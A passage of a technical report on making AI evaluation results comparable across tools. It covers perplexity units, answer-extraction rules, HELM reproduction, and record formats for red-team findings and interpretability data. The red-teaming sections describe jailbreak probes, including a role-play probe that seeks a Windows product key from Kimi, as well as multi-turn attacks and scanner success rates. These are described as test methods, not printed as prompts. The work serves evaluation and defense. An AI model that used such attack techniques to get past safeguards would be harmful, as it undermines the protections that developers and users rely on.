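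Verma also put the same five solved examples in five different orders, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 1,000 questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Five orders on one model don't show how large the effect usually is. But an aggregate record with the model, harness, temperature and number of examples would be the same for all five runs. The difference would appear only in the full prompts, which belong in the instance-level file.

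### Perplexity, where exact conversion is possible

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Researchers often measure perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to check whether compression has damaged a model.

Batzner and colleagues compare two programs that report perplexity differently. A script from the makers of GPTQ, a compression method, averages over tokens, while lm-eval-harness averages over words. If *L* is the total loss (the sum of −ln *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next), the formulas are:

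token perplexity = e^(*L* / *N*_tokens)

word perplexity = e^(*L* / *N*_words)

Taking the logarithm of the first formula gives *L* = *N*_tokens × ln(token perplexity). Substituting this into the second gives:

word perplexity = (token perplexity)^(*N*_tokens / *N*_words)

The exponent is the average number of tokens per word. Batzner and colleagues don't report it, but dividing the logarithm of the word perplexity by that of the token perplexity gives the value their figures imply:

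| Model | Token perplexity | Word perplexity | Implied tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 | 1.28 |

The exponent that converts perplexity per token to perplexity per word depends on the tokenizer, the part of a model that splits text into tokens. If a converter used OPT's exponent for Llama-2, it would turn Llama-2's per-token perplexity of 5.47 into 5.97 per word instead of 8.79. The choice of unit also affects comparisons between models. OPT's perplexity is about twice Llama-2's per token, but only 1.4 times as high per word.

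To convert a score, an analyst needs the token and word counts for the same test text. For perplexity per byte, which lm-eval-harness also reports, the analyst also needs the byte count. If the record lacks these counts but identifies the exact text and tokenizer, anyone can recount without running the model.

The calculation assumes that *L* is the same in both programs, as Batzner and colleagues state. If the programs prepared the text differently or gave the model different amounts of preceding context, the losses would differ and the implied exponents would be wrong. The value for OPT looks low because tokenizers usually split many English words, so it is worth checking against real counts.

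Every Eval Ever's converter keeps `word_perplexity` and `byte_perplexity` as separate names, and contributors gave the per-token perplexity in the GPTQ results its own name. The separate names keep readers from treating these scores as directly comparable, but a valid comparison still depends on the word, byte and token counts.

### Scoring saved replies again

When a model writes out its answer to a test question, a program has to find the answer in the reply before scoring it. Verma saved Qwen3-8B's replies to 1,319 school maths problems and applied three rules for finding the answer to the same text. Taking the last number in each reply gave an accuracy of 90.4%. Taking the number after an agreed marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "final answer" and for equals signs, gave 54.6% because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

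*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) reports an even larger gap. On its civics questions, one model scored 20.8% when a program searched the reply for an answer pattern and 93.9% when the program read the answer from a marked box. The pattern search once returned the letter W, which wasn't one of the options. The benchmark's developers now publish each accuracy score with the share of replies that their program could read.

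A score can depend as much on how unreadable replies are handled as on the rule for reading them. In one task of AthenaBench, a cybersecurity test, models rate software vulnerabilities using a standard severity code. The released scores leave out replies with unreadable codes, which affects nine of the ten models. When *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) rescored the same replies and counted each unreadable code as the worst possible error, scores fell by up to 85.4 percentage points.

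Suppose a model answers 100 questions, a program can read 30 of the replies, and 27 of those are correct. The model's accuracy is 90% if the unreadable replies are left out and 27% if they count as wrong. Either choice can be reasonable, depending on whether following the answer format is part of the test. The lm-eval-harness converter writes 0.0 for a missing score, which counts the reply as wrong without a warning to the user.

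An analyst who has the full replies and the answer key can avoid this problem by using the same rule for extracting answers, and the same policy on unreadable replies, for every model. Every Eval Ever requires each instance-level line to record how the harness extracted the answer, so a reader can see which rule produced the original score.

Rescoring can't recover text that the model never wrote. When Verma limited Qwen3-8B's replies to maths problems to 256 tokens, 59.2% of the replies reached the limit and accuracy was 51.6%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens on the same problems, only 0.2% reached it and accuracy was 93.2%. The Inspect converter keeps the reason each reply ended, so an analyst can identify the truncated replies but can't tell from the record how the model would have finished them.

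### Reproducing HELM's published results

Batzner and colleagues also tested how well shared records reveal differences between two runs of the same evaluation. They took HELM's published results for Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B on fourteen single-turn benchmarks, ran the same evaluations themselves, and converted both sets to Every Eval Ever. They matched items by the hash of the prompt and reference answer and counted how often an item's two scores were equal.

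Items matched in 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The three failures were all on Entity-Matching, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if two product listings describe the same product.

Both sets of Entity-Matching records had 1,000 items with the same numbering, but none of the hashes matched. HELM builds a table of candidate pairs and draws a random sample from it with a fixed seed. A newer version of pandas, a Python library for handling tables, put the rows in a different order, so the same seed selected different pairs. Batzner and colleagues confirmed this by running HELM with old and new versions of its supporting software. If they had matched items by number, they would have compared scores on unrelated questions without noticing.

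Pythia's published replies on a synthetic reasoning benchmark were all empty and scored zero, while its replies in the new run had text and scored low but above zero. HELM's files showed that Pythia had produced text in the original run too, but each reply began with a line break, which HELM had set as the stop signal, so the software cut everything after it. The original run apparently used a hosted service, Together.ai, and the new one used Hugging Face's software on a local machine.

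On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for each of the three models. HELM samples answers at a temperature of 1.0 for this benchmark, so two runs should differ somewhat. If a model has probability *p* of getting an item right in each run, the two runs agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If every item had a 4% chance of success, two runs would agree on 92.3% of items, almost entirely because both failed. With a 50% chance, they would agree on only half. Agreement is higher when some items are much easier than others, so we can't infer the success rate from the observed 92%. That figure is consistent with random sampling, as Batzner and colleagues conclude, but it is weak evidence that the two setups were equivalent. The published files also stored one reply per item, while the new ones stored five.

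Some smaller differences, mostly for Pythia, remain unexplained. They could come from the copy of the model, its numerical precision, its tokenizer or the software that ran it, but there isn't enough evidence to tell which.

The shared records showed all of these differences because they held prompts, replies and scores for each item. But they often didn't show the cause, because it lay in software beneath the harness. The schema has no dedicated field for the pandas version, and HELM cut text from Pythia's replies before the converter read them. To find the causes, Batzner and colleagues had to go back to HELM's original files and source code, and many other evaluators don't publish theirs.

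The study also tests an easier case than conversion between harnesses, because HELM produced both sets of results. HELM and lm-eval-harness word their MMLU prompts differently, so their prompt hashes would probably not match for any question.

### How much context the records contain

Batzner and colleagues measured how often contributors filled in particular fields, giving each of the 31 reporting formats equal weight:

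| Field | Average share of rows filled |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source address or dataset repository | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum tokens | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |

Most records therefore identify the model and the metric but not how the evaluator ran the model. Weighting each format equally also makes the database look more complete than it is. If one format has 90 rows with no platform listed and another has 10 rows that all include one, the average over formats is 50%, although only 10% of the rows include a platform.

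The platform is missing from more than 98% of the database's rows. About 81% don't report it and another 18% list it as "unknown". Most rows come from papers, and a converter can't extract details that the papers omit. Verma cites a survey of machine-learning papers in *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), which identified 9,018 papers that ran language models locally. Among those that released no code, only about 36% named the software that ran the model.

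The 98% figure probably overstates the gap slightly, because a complete record of a local run can name the engine and leave the platform blank.

Developers' own reports are the least complete. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The outside evaluators reported 16.6% of the basic settings needed to reproduce a result, and the developers reported 0.0%. No agent benchmark result in the survey included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

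### Why a complete record may still not be enough

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tested whether the missing platform matters. They ran three small models in five software frameworks on six benchmarks. In one part of the study, they turned off random sampling and used the same settings in every framework, so any remaining difference came from the frameworks.

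Switching from Hugging Face's basic software to vLLM, a faster program, barely changed the scores of Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, but it shifted Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores by an average of 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. Switching to Ollama shifted Llama's scores by 5.5 points and Gemma's by 1.0. Ollama uses its own converted copy of each model's weights, which may explain part of the shift. The effects may differ in models larger than these, which had at most about 1.5 billion parameters.

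A reader who knows the platform can suspect a difference of a few points, but can't subtract a standard amount to correct for it. The same was true of the scoring methods for MMLU.

For agents, the scaffold has a similar role. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which calls the scaffold a "harness", cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The model scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code.

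Shi and colleagues offer some evidence that such differences matter less on average than differences between models. In a statistical model of their Harbor results, the gap between the best and worst of eight models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst of four scaffolds. Part of that ratio may come from comparing eight models with only four scaffolds, since a larger group tends to have more extreme members. An average can also hide large effects in particular pairs of model and scaffold, such as the switch to Claude Code that helped one version of Claude Opus on CORE-Bench Hard and hurt another. The result supports using mixed records to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to rank two models a few points apart.

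### What a format can repair

Whether a shared format can restore a score's meaning depends on what differed between the two evaluations:

| What differed | What the records must hold | What an analyst can do without a new run |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per token or per word | both counts for the same text | convert exactly, if the total loss is the same |
| Rule for finding the answer | full replies and answer key | score all replies by one rule |
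| Treatment of unreadable replies | outcome for every item | recalculate with one policy |
| Choice of test items | content hash for each item | compare only the items in common |
| Limit on reply length | reason each reply ended | identify truncated replies |
| Prompt or order of examples | full prompt | detect the difference |
| Platform or engine | name and version | detect the difference |

The first four rows support the case for conversion, but three of them require instance-level records. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish these records in a unified schema, partly so that researchers can study individual questions and find contaminated ones. The evidence on scoring rules gives a more immediate reason to publish them. If a lab releases the model's replies, others can correct a scoring choice they disagree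 with.

The sceptics are right about most of the scores now in Every Eval Ever's database. Without the model's replies or full settings, an analyst usually can't correct these scores and often can't detect a difference. The supporters' case is stronger for logs from current harnesses, which contain much more of the necessary data. But even a complete log can't show what a model would have written with a different prompt, a longer limit or another platform.

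When two scores disagree, users also need to know whether the difference is large enough to matter. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. They apply the same threshold to every benchmark and ignore sampling error, so some of these 94 differences may be due to chance, particularly on small tests.

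When a decision depends on a close comparison, the remaining option is to run the models again under one procedure. Stanford CRFM, the university centre that runs HELM, did this in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). It tested the major models on all of MMLU with the same five examples per subject, published every prompt and reply, and compared the results with the developers' own scores. It still had to use different prompts for Claude.

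## Whether red-team findings can be exchanged

Testers can settle a dispute over a benchmark score by running every model on the same questions. Disputes over red-team results are harder to settle because each tool uses its own attacks and its own test of whether they worked. A finding can still be useful without being comparable, because if one laboratory records a prompt that breaks a model, another can try it on its own system. Current formats are much better for sharing such leads than for comparing success rates.

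### What a finding has to state

The recipient of a red-team finding needs to know the target system and its version, because the provider may have changed the model since the test. The finding must also include the input, or an identifier for it if the tester withholds the text to prevent misuse. The number of attempts shows whether an attack always works or worked once in 500 tries. The detector and its verdict show what the tester counted as a failure, and severity helps a developer decide what to fix first. Disclosure status shows whether the developer knows about the problem and whether the recipient may share the finding.

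*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists garak, PyRIT and promptfoo among the most widely adopted red-teaming frameworks. PyRIT holds conversations with a target and stores every message in a database. Promptfoo, which is now part of OpenAI but remains open source, runs tests that users define in a configuration file. Their documented records cover the seven items unevenly:

| Item | garak | PyRIT | promptfoo |
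|---|---|---|---|
| Target | `generator` | `target_identifier`, with settings | `provider` |
| Input | `prompt` | text before and after conversion | text of the attack |
| Attempts | all in the report, only hits in the hit log | one result per attack | one result per test |
| Detector | `detector` | `scorer_class_identifier` | plugin and grader's reason |
| Verdict | `score` | `outcome` and `score_value` | `success` |
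| Severity | no dedicated field | no dedicated field | `metadata.severity` |
| Disclosure status | no dedicated field | no dedicated field | no dedicated field |

Promptfoo's *Findings and Reports* describes a status field in the Enterprise version, where users can mark a finding as fixed, ignored or a false positive. The field tracks work inside one company but does not record whether the model's developer has received a report.

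PyRIT records the input in the most detail. It can translate, encode or otherwise rewrite a prompt before sending it, and it keeps both versions. A recipient needs the rewritten text to repeat the attack and the original to understand it. PyRIT also stores a hash of its components' settings, so two testers can check that they used the same configuration.

The verdict fields are the easiest to misread. In PyRIT, an outcome of `SUCCESS` means that the attack worked, but according to DefectDojo's *Promptfoo (LLM eval & red-teaming)*, `success: true` in promptfoo means that the model resisted it. In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, an attack that stopped with an error always has `passed` set to true, according to Strands Agents' *Reading the report*.

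Suppose 100 attacks produce 20 failures by the model, 70 refusals and 10 errors. A dashboard that treated the three fields as equivalent would show 20% for PyRIT, 70% for promptfoo and 80% for Strands Agents. DefectDojo's converter avoids the problem for promptfoo by reversing the field's meaning and skipping errors.

### From a garak report to an AVID record

garak's full report has one JSON object per line, and each line states its type. An attempt line has a status of 0 if garak has not sent the prompt, 1 if it has a reply but no judgement, and 2 if it has both. A converter should count only attempts with status 2. After each pairing of a probe with a detector, garak adds an `eval` line with the totals.

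If garak had run the ten wordings from section 4 on Gemma-2-2B, 20 times each, the `eval` line might contain the following (the probe and detector are hypothetical):

```json
{
  "entry_type": "eval",
  "probe": "custom.AbuseWordings",
  "detector": "custom.AbuseKeywords",
  "passed": 176,
  "total_evaluated": 200,
  "nones": 0,
  "hit_at_k": {
    "1": { "score": 0.12, "prompts": 10 },
    "5": { "score": 0.36, "prompts": 10 },
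    "20": { "score": 0.60, "prompts": 10 }
  }
}
```

The `nones` field counts replies that the detector could not score. The three hit rates come from the same 200 replies. Each gives the chance that at least one of *k* attempts with a prompt succeeds, averaged over the prompts. For a prompt with *n* replies, of which *c* are failures, the estimate is

hit@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

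where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* replies from *n*. With one attempt, the average is 12%. With 20, it is 60%, because six of the ten wordings worked at least once. garak reports the higher figures because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. A record that gives a success rate without *k* could mean any of the three.

garak adds a confidence interval when it has at least 30 replies. It also grades each result against a set of recently tested models. That grade can change when the comparison set changes, so a recipient should rely on the counts.

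AVID publishes garak results in a much shorter form. One record, AVID (2026), concerns a role-play probe that tries to obtain a Windows 11 product key from the model Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. It names the model's developer, the service that ran it, the probe and the date. Its scores are as follows:

| Detector | Passed | Total | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| `productkey.Win5x5` | 5 | 6 | 83.3% |
| `mitigation.MitigationBypass` | 2 | 6 | 33.3% |

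The first detector looks for text formatted like a product key, and the second looks for signs that the model failed to refuse. Their results can differ and both be right, because a model can comply without producing a key. According to the text above the scores, AVID counted failures, but the column is headed "Passed". A reader who followed the text would mistake five passes for five failures.

The published record leaves out the prompts, the replies, the hit rates for different values of *k* and any confidence interval. The interval would be wide, because one hit in six independent replies is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to 64%. Another tester could learn from this record that the probe is worth running on Kimi, but would need garak's original report to check either score.

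The connection between AVID and garak has changed since it began. In *AVID Announces Integration with garak, a Vulnerability Scanner for LLMs*, Derczynski, Anderson and Majumdar told users to run garak's AVID export option (see section 1) and submit the result through a web form. garak's *report (AVID)* still documents the export command, but its example is a scan of a 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

AVID now has its own converter, a Python package that imports garak scans. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* describes the package as part of a 2026 release and also reports 277 new reports, including garak results. AVID's *Database* lists dozens of them dated 20 February 2026. The integration was therefore in use this year, and AVID's package is the better documented way to use it. It is unclear whether garak's older command works with garak's current reports. Giskard, another red-teaming tool, also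 has an AVID export, but the page describing it, *AVID*, is now in Giskard's legacy documentation.

AVID's package also reads Inspect logs. It extracts details of the model, the scores and the dataset, and standardizes developer names, according to Majumdar and Raj in *AVID Announces the Inspect AI connector, contributes Bias Benchmarks*. One schema can therefore hold results from both an evaluation harness and a red-teaming tool, without changes to either tool. The schema links their results only as summaries, which are enough for a searchable catalogue but not for replaying an attack.

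AVID distinguishes a report, which documents one occurrence, from a vulnerability, which is a recurring failure. It currently publishes new reports but no new vulnerabilities, because the field has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. Its reports range from an "issue", based on a few examples, to a "detection", where a measurement passes a threshold or statistical test. The Kimi record is one step below a detection. Ranking reports by strength of evidence helps recipients decide which leads to follow first.

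Other tools can also write garak's format. ai-blackteam, a small red-teaming tool, exports all five record types that it identifies in garak's reports. It sets the garak version to `0.0.0-ai-blackteam-export`, so readers who check that field can tell that garak didn't run the tests. Garak's analysis programs can read the export, but the verdicts in it come from ai-blackteam.

### Two detectors and the same 100 replies

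Suppose a tester collects 100 replies from Gemma-2-2B, and a person who reads them all finds 20 abusive. A keyword detector flags 31 replies, including some where the model quotes an insult in order to reject it. A second model, acting as a judge, flags 22. The numbers in brackets are the truly abusive replies in each group:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword detector flags | 15 (14) | 16 (1) | 31 (15) |
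| Keyword detector passes | 7 (4) | 62 (1) | 69 (5) |
| Total | 22 (18) | 78 (2) | 100 (20) |

The detectors disagree on 23 replies, but their failure rates differ by only 9 percentage points because disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out. Two detectors could even produce the same rate while flagging entirely different replies.

An analyst can correct both rates if each detector's errors are known. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes. The corrected rate is

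(share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The keyword detector flags 15 of the 20 abusive replies and passes 64 of the 80 harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 0.75 and its specificity 0.80. The judge's figures are 0.90 and 0.95. The corrections are:

Keyword detector: (0.31 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20

Judge: (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.20

Both now agree exactly with the human reader, because the error rates come from the same 100 replies. In practice, a tester would have to measure these rates on other data, where the detector may make different mistakes.

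garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes a file of such measurements, based on replies labeled by people and by models. Its `hit_recall` field corresponds to sensitivity and `pass_recall` to specificity. garak's confidence intervals can take these errors into account, but garak has not measured all its detectors, and it treats an unmeasured one as perfect. A shared finding should therefore state which error rates the tester used, if any.

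The correction fixes the rate but doesn't identify the misjudged replies. A recipient with only the keyword detector's hit log would get 31 replies, 16 of them false alarms, and would not see the five abusive replies the detector missed. The full report keeps every reply, so the recipient can judge them all again. Promptfoo has a setting that leaves the raw outputs out of the file, which can make this impossible. Promptfoo's *Output Formats* recommends that setting for large evaluations.

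### Shared labels and measured disagreement

Several projects offer common names for attacks and failures. OWASP, a software-security organisation, lists ten main risks for applications that use language models. MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. AVID has its own categories and lets users attach others in a format from MISP, a platform for sharing information about security threats. According to AVID's *garak*, garak's probes already carry AVID labels.

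These labels help users find related records. They do not make the success rates comparable, because two tools can attach one label to different prompts and different definitions of success. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, provide an early example. They ran four scanners against the same four models and grouped the attacks into common categories. These are the reported success rates for jailbreaks:

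| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |

GPT-4o's rate under one label ranges from 8% to 55% depending on the scanner. The ranking of the models also changes: Command R is the weakest of the four in garak's results and the second strongest in PyRIT's. A buyer who combined these results by category would be comparing scanners as much as models.

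Brokman and colleagues also labeled just over 1,000 replies by hand to measure the scanners' mistakes. They put garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks at 37% in its worst category. They found PyRIT's model-based judges the most reliable, but that ranking is uncertain because their table gives PyRIT errors as low as 0.01%, which a sample of that size could not measure. Some fractions may have been printed as percentages. All four tools have changed since 2024, so the figures do not describe their current versions.

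A later study, *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), covers a newer version of garak. It compared the verdicts of garak's usual detectors with those of a general-purpose judge model on about 23,000 replies from three models. The verdicts differed for more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and for more than 50% in six. The disagreement was 97% in the category called Misleading and 1.3% in Continuation.

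The 97% figure shows that the two methods applied opposite tests, but it doesn't show which was right. garak's detectors often look for one specific behaviour, while the judge was given a general description of a successful attack. To estimate accuracy, Erez and colleagues used a third model to check the replies. By this measure, replacing garak's detectors with the judge raised accuracy from 72% to 89% on the categories with high disagreement. A check against human labels supported the third model's verdicts, but the main estimate depends on one model's classification of which attacks succeeded.

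The study also estimates that a reported success rate can vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the judge. Two of the researchers also worked on the 2024 comparison, so a replication by another group would be valuable. The size of the disagreement is still hard to dismiss, because both judges scored the same replies. A red-team format that omits the detector's name and version leaves out one of the main causes of the score.

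### Formats from software security

Programmers already exchange code-scanner results in SARIF, a JSON format from the standards body OASIS. *Output formats*, part of the documentation for the security-scanning tool ASH, lists code editors and the scanning services of GitHub and GitLab as SARIF's main uses. Promptfoo Enterprise can export findings to SARIF, so a company can see a jailbreak and an ordinary software bug in one list. According to Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security*, direct output for SonarQube, a code-quality service, is available only to Enterprise users.

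STIX, also from OASIS, describes security threats as linked objects, such as an attack technique, a piece of software and a record that someone observed the technique in use. Promptfoo's list of export formats doesn't include it. The two standards could hold parts of a red-team finding as follows:

| Part of a finding | SARIF | STIX |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | custom property | software object |
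| Type of attack | rule identifier | attack-pattern object |
| Number of failures | occurrence count | count in a sighting |
| Number of attempts | custom property | custom property |
| Detector | scanner's name and version | custom property |
| Severity | level | custom property |
| Disclosure status | custom property | partly, as limits on sharing |

SARIF suits code because a scanner can point to a file and a line, but a model's failure has no such location, and the developer may have no line to correct. STIX better suits a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, since one attack object can link to many products. STIX can also mark who may receive a record, which covers part of the disclosure status.

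Neither format has a standard field for the number of attempts. Code scanners rarely need one, because an unchanged program with a bug on line 40 will still have it in the next scan. A model may fail in one scan and pass in the next without any change. GitHub's code scanning treats an alert as fixed when a later scan no longer reports it. If an attack works 12% of the time and each scan tries it five times, the chance that a scan misses it is

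0.88⁵ = 0.53

More than half of the scans would show the problem as fixed. The tester would need 37 attempts per scan to bring the chance of this below 1%. A custom property can hold the number of attempts, but GitHub would not use it to decide whether to close the alert.

When DefectDojo matches findings from repeated scans, it identifies a garak finding by the probe, its goal and the model's name. It ignores the exact prompt, the reply and the severity, which can all change from one scan to the next. This prevents a long list of near-duplicates. But if a provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name, DefectDojo will record the new model's failures under the old model's entry.

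DefectDojo also assigns each finding a number from CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. Prompt injection, where hidden or hostile instructions override the developer's, has its own entry. Most other garak probes go under a general entry for poor checking of AI output, which groups toxic language with false claims. Severity ratings are also inconsistent, so two findings marked "high" may have been rated by unrelated rules. For promptfoo, DefectDojo uses the tool's own rating, or "medium" if there is none. For garak, it infers a rating, which it raises for jailbreaks and lowers for toxicity, and many keyword detectors score every hit 1.0.

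*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standardized AI flaw reports, which people fill in, unlike the formats designed for scanners. It also calls for disclosure programs that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a way to pass reports to every developer who may be affected. Reports need to reach multiple developers because attacks often transfer between models, and AVID's list has dozens of entries titled "Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak". A flaw report can supply the severity, context and disclosure status that scanners leave out, but it can't replace the scanner's log of the attempts behind the claim, so the two records should refer to each other.

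### Turning a finding into a repeatable test

In section 1, the tester turned a garak prompt into an Inspect task with the same criterion for failure. To make the test repeatable, the tester also has to copy the text that the model actually received, fix the model's version and settings, and choose a number of attempts. In PyRIT's records, the text to copy is the converted version. Promptfoo can export only the failed tests, which shortens the work.

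An export of only the successful prompts is useful for debugging but misleading as a measure of progress. Suppose each of 100 prompts has a 12% chance of breaking the model, and a scan tries each once. About 12 will succeed. If the tester reruns only those 12 on the same unchanged model, only one or two are likely to succeed again, and the developer will appear to have fixed nearly 90% of the failures. The tester can avoid this by rerunning each prompt many times before any fix, or by rerunning all 100 afterwards.

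Attacks that adapt to the model's replies are harder to preserve. In PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, an attacking model writes each message after reading the target's last reply. Brokman and colleagues point out that the judge both evaluates the replies and decides whether the conversation continues. A different judge would therefore have changed the conversation as well as the verdict. Judging saved replies again works for single prompts, but it cannot recover the messages that the attacker would have sent under a different judge.

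If an attack succeeds on its fifth message, the tester can save the five messages and send them to another model in the same order. If the attack also succeeds on the new model, the finding has transferred. But if the new model refuses the first request, the second message may thank it for help it never gave. A pass then shows only that this script failed, and an attacker who could respond to the refusal might still succeed.

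The alternative is to share the procedure and let it produce a new conversation each time. PyRIT can store much of what this requires, including the attacker's goal, the number of turns, and the settings for the attack, target and scorer. The recipient also needs the same attacking model, which its provider may have updated or withdrawn. Even with the same model, the conversations will differ, so the test needs repeated runs and a reported success rate rather than a single pass or fail.

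The number of attempts is also less obvious for these attacks. PyRIT's `executed_turns` field counts the turns in one attack, and a separate field lists related conversations. Some garak probes search a tree of possible prompts, and a garak command displays everything the search explored. If a tester shares only the successful branch, an attack that needed 300 prompts looks as easy as one that needed five. The record should include the whole search, or at least its size and stopping rule. A harness can then run the saved script as a quick regular check and the full search before a major release.

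## Whether interpretability results fit a shared record

Replaying an attack can confirm that a model fails, but to find out why, a tester has to examine the model's activations, which are harder to pass between tools than prompts or scores. A reader can understand that Gemma-2-2B produced abuse in 12% of 200 runs without having the model. To interpret "feature 4410 had a value of 6.2", the reader also needs to know which weights the tester loaded, how the tokenizer split the prompt, which layer and token position the value came from, and which feature dictionary the number 4410 refers to.

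A feature dictionary is a separately trained component that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one token. Hanna and colleagues, who developed circuit-tracer, give its general form. If *h* is the vector of activations, the feature values *z* are

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

where *f* never gives a negative value. The dictionary then computes its output, W_dec z + b_dec. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to reproduce the activations it received. A transcoder tries to predict what one part of the model will produce from that part's input. Two dictionaries for the same model number their features differently, and they may not find the same features at all.

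### One location, several names

Before two tools can compare activations, they have to agree on where in the model to look. Most language models have a residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads and adds to. The residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B has at least five names:

| Software | Name |
|---|---|
| TransformerLens, older system | `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` |
| TransformerLens, current system | `blocks.12.hook_out` |
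| NNsight | `model.model.layers[12].output` |
| nnterp | `model.layers_output[12]` |
| EleutherAI's SAE library | `layers.12` |

NNsight works directly on Hugging Face's version of a model and uses its component names, which vary between model families. For example, the layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 but at `model.model.layers` in LLaMA (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*). TransformerLens used to rewrite each model in its own code to make the names uniform. According to TransformerLens, every difference between the rewritten model and the original was a possible source of bugs. Version 3 therefore wraps the Hugging Face model instead.

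A table of equivalent names would not solve the problem, because the numbers can change while the name stays the same. The older TransformerLens system adjusted a model's weights when loading it, for example so that the values in GPT-2's residual stream averaged zero. TransformerLens now leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for the adjustment. The project describes this as the biggest change in the library's behaviour.

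Suppose the residual stream holds the values (3, 1, 2). Centering subtracts their average, leaving (1, −1, 0). GPT-2 makes the same predictions either way, because its next step subtracts the average anyway. But a feature that fires when the first value exceeds 2 is active only before centering. SAELens' *Usage Guide*, which documents a library for training and using SAEs, warns that the older default, which centers activations, "may break your SAE", since most SAEs were trained on unadjusted activations.

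An update to other software can have a similar effect. Until version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, each Llama or Qwen layer returned a tuple, a list whose first item held the activations. They now return the activations directly. Code that still takes the first item gets the activations for only the first prompt in a batch, and Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments.

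The documentation can also be ambiguous. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` as the new name for both `hook_resid_mid` and `hook_attn_out`. In the older system, `hook_resid_mid` was the residual stream after the attention step, and `hook_attn_out` was only what attention had added to it. Both have the same shape, so a shape check would not detect a mix-up.

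Dumas wrote nnterp to give NNsight users one set of names without changing the underlying models. It covers more than 50 model variants. When it loads a model, it checks that the outputs have the expected shapes, that attention probabilities add up to 1, and that changing an activation changes the model's output. These checks caught the change in version 4.54 on the first day. Dumas calls them sanity checks rather than guarantees, and says access to attention probabilities may break with new Hugging Face releases.

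### Which files more than one tool can read

nnterp and TransformerLens 3 let researchers run the same code on many models, but neither defines a file for the results. The files that exist cover different parts of the work:

| Format | Contents | Written by | Read by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's graph JSON | attribution graph | circuit-tracer and other research code | Neuronpedia, circuit-motifs |
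| Neuronpedia's feature details | example texts for each feature | dictionary makers | Neuronpedia, circuit-tracer's viewer |
| SAELens folder | dictionary weights and settings | SAELens and other training code | SAELens |
| circuit-tracer's `.pt` file | unpruned attribution graph | circuit-tracer | circuit-tracer |

None of these formats covers activations, dictionaries and graphs together. Neuronpedia's graph schema comes closest to a shared format because independent programs use it. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes one such program, Michael J. Kenney's circuit-motifs, which looks for recurring patterns of links in any Neuronpedia-compatible graph. Kenney built it without having to change circuit-tracer or Neuronpedia.

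The schema can now also hold new kinds of results. Early graphs showed how features influenced one another but not why the model attended to a particular word. The research group OpenMOSS added features for attention, and Neuronpedia now displays them for one model, Qwen3-1.7B. The schema stores the extra information in optional fields, so older graphs remain valid.

In the schema's description, the required `scan` field identifies both the model and the dictionaries, but according to the same description, Neuronpedia uses it "as a model ID only". A separate field for the dictionary is optional. The schema has no dedicated field for the weights revision or the tokenizer, though a researcher could add fields for them because the schema allows extra fields.

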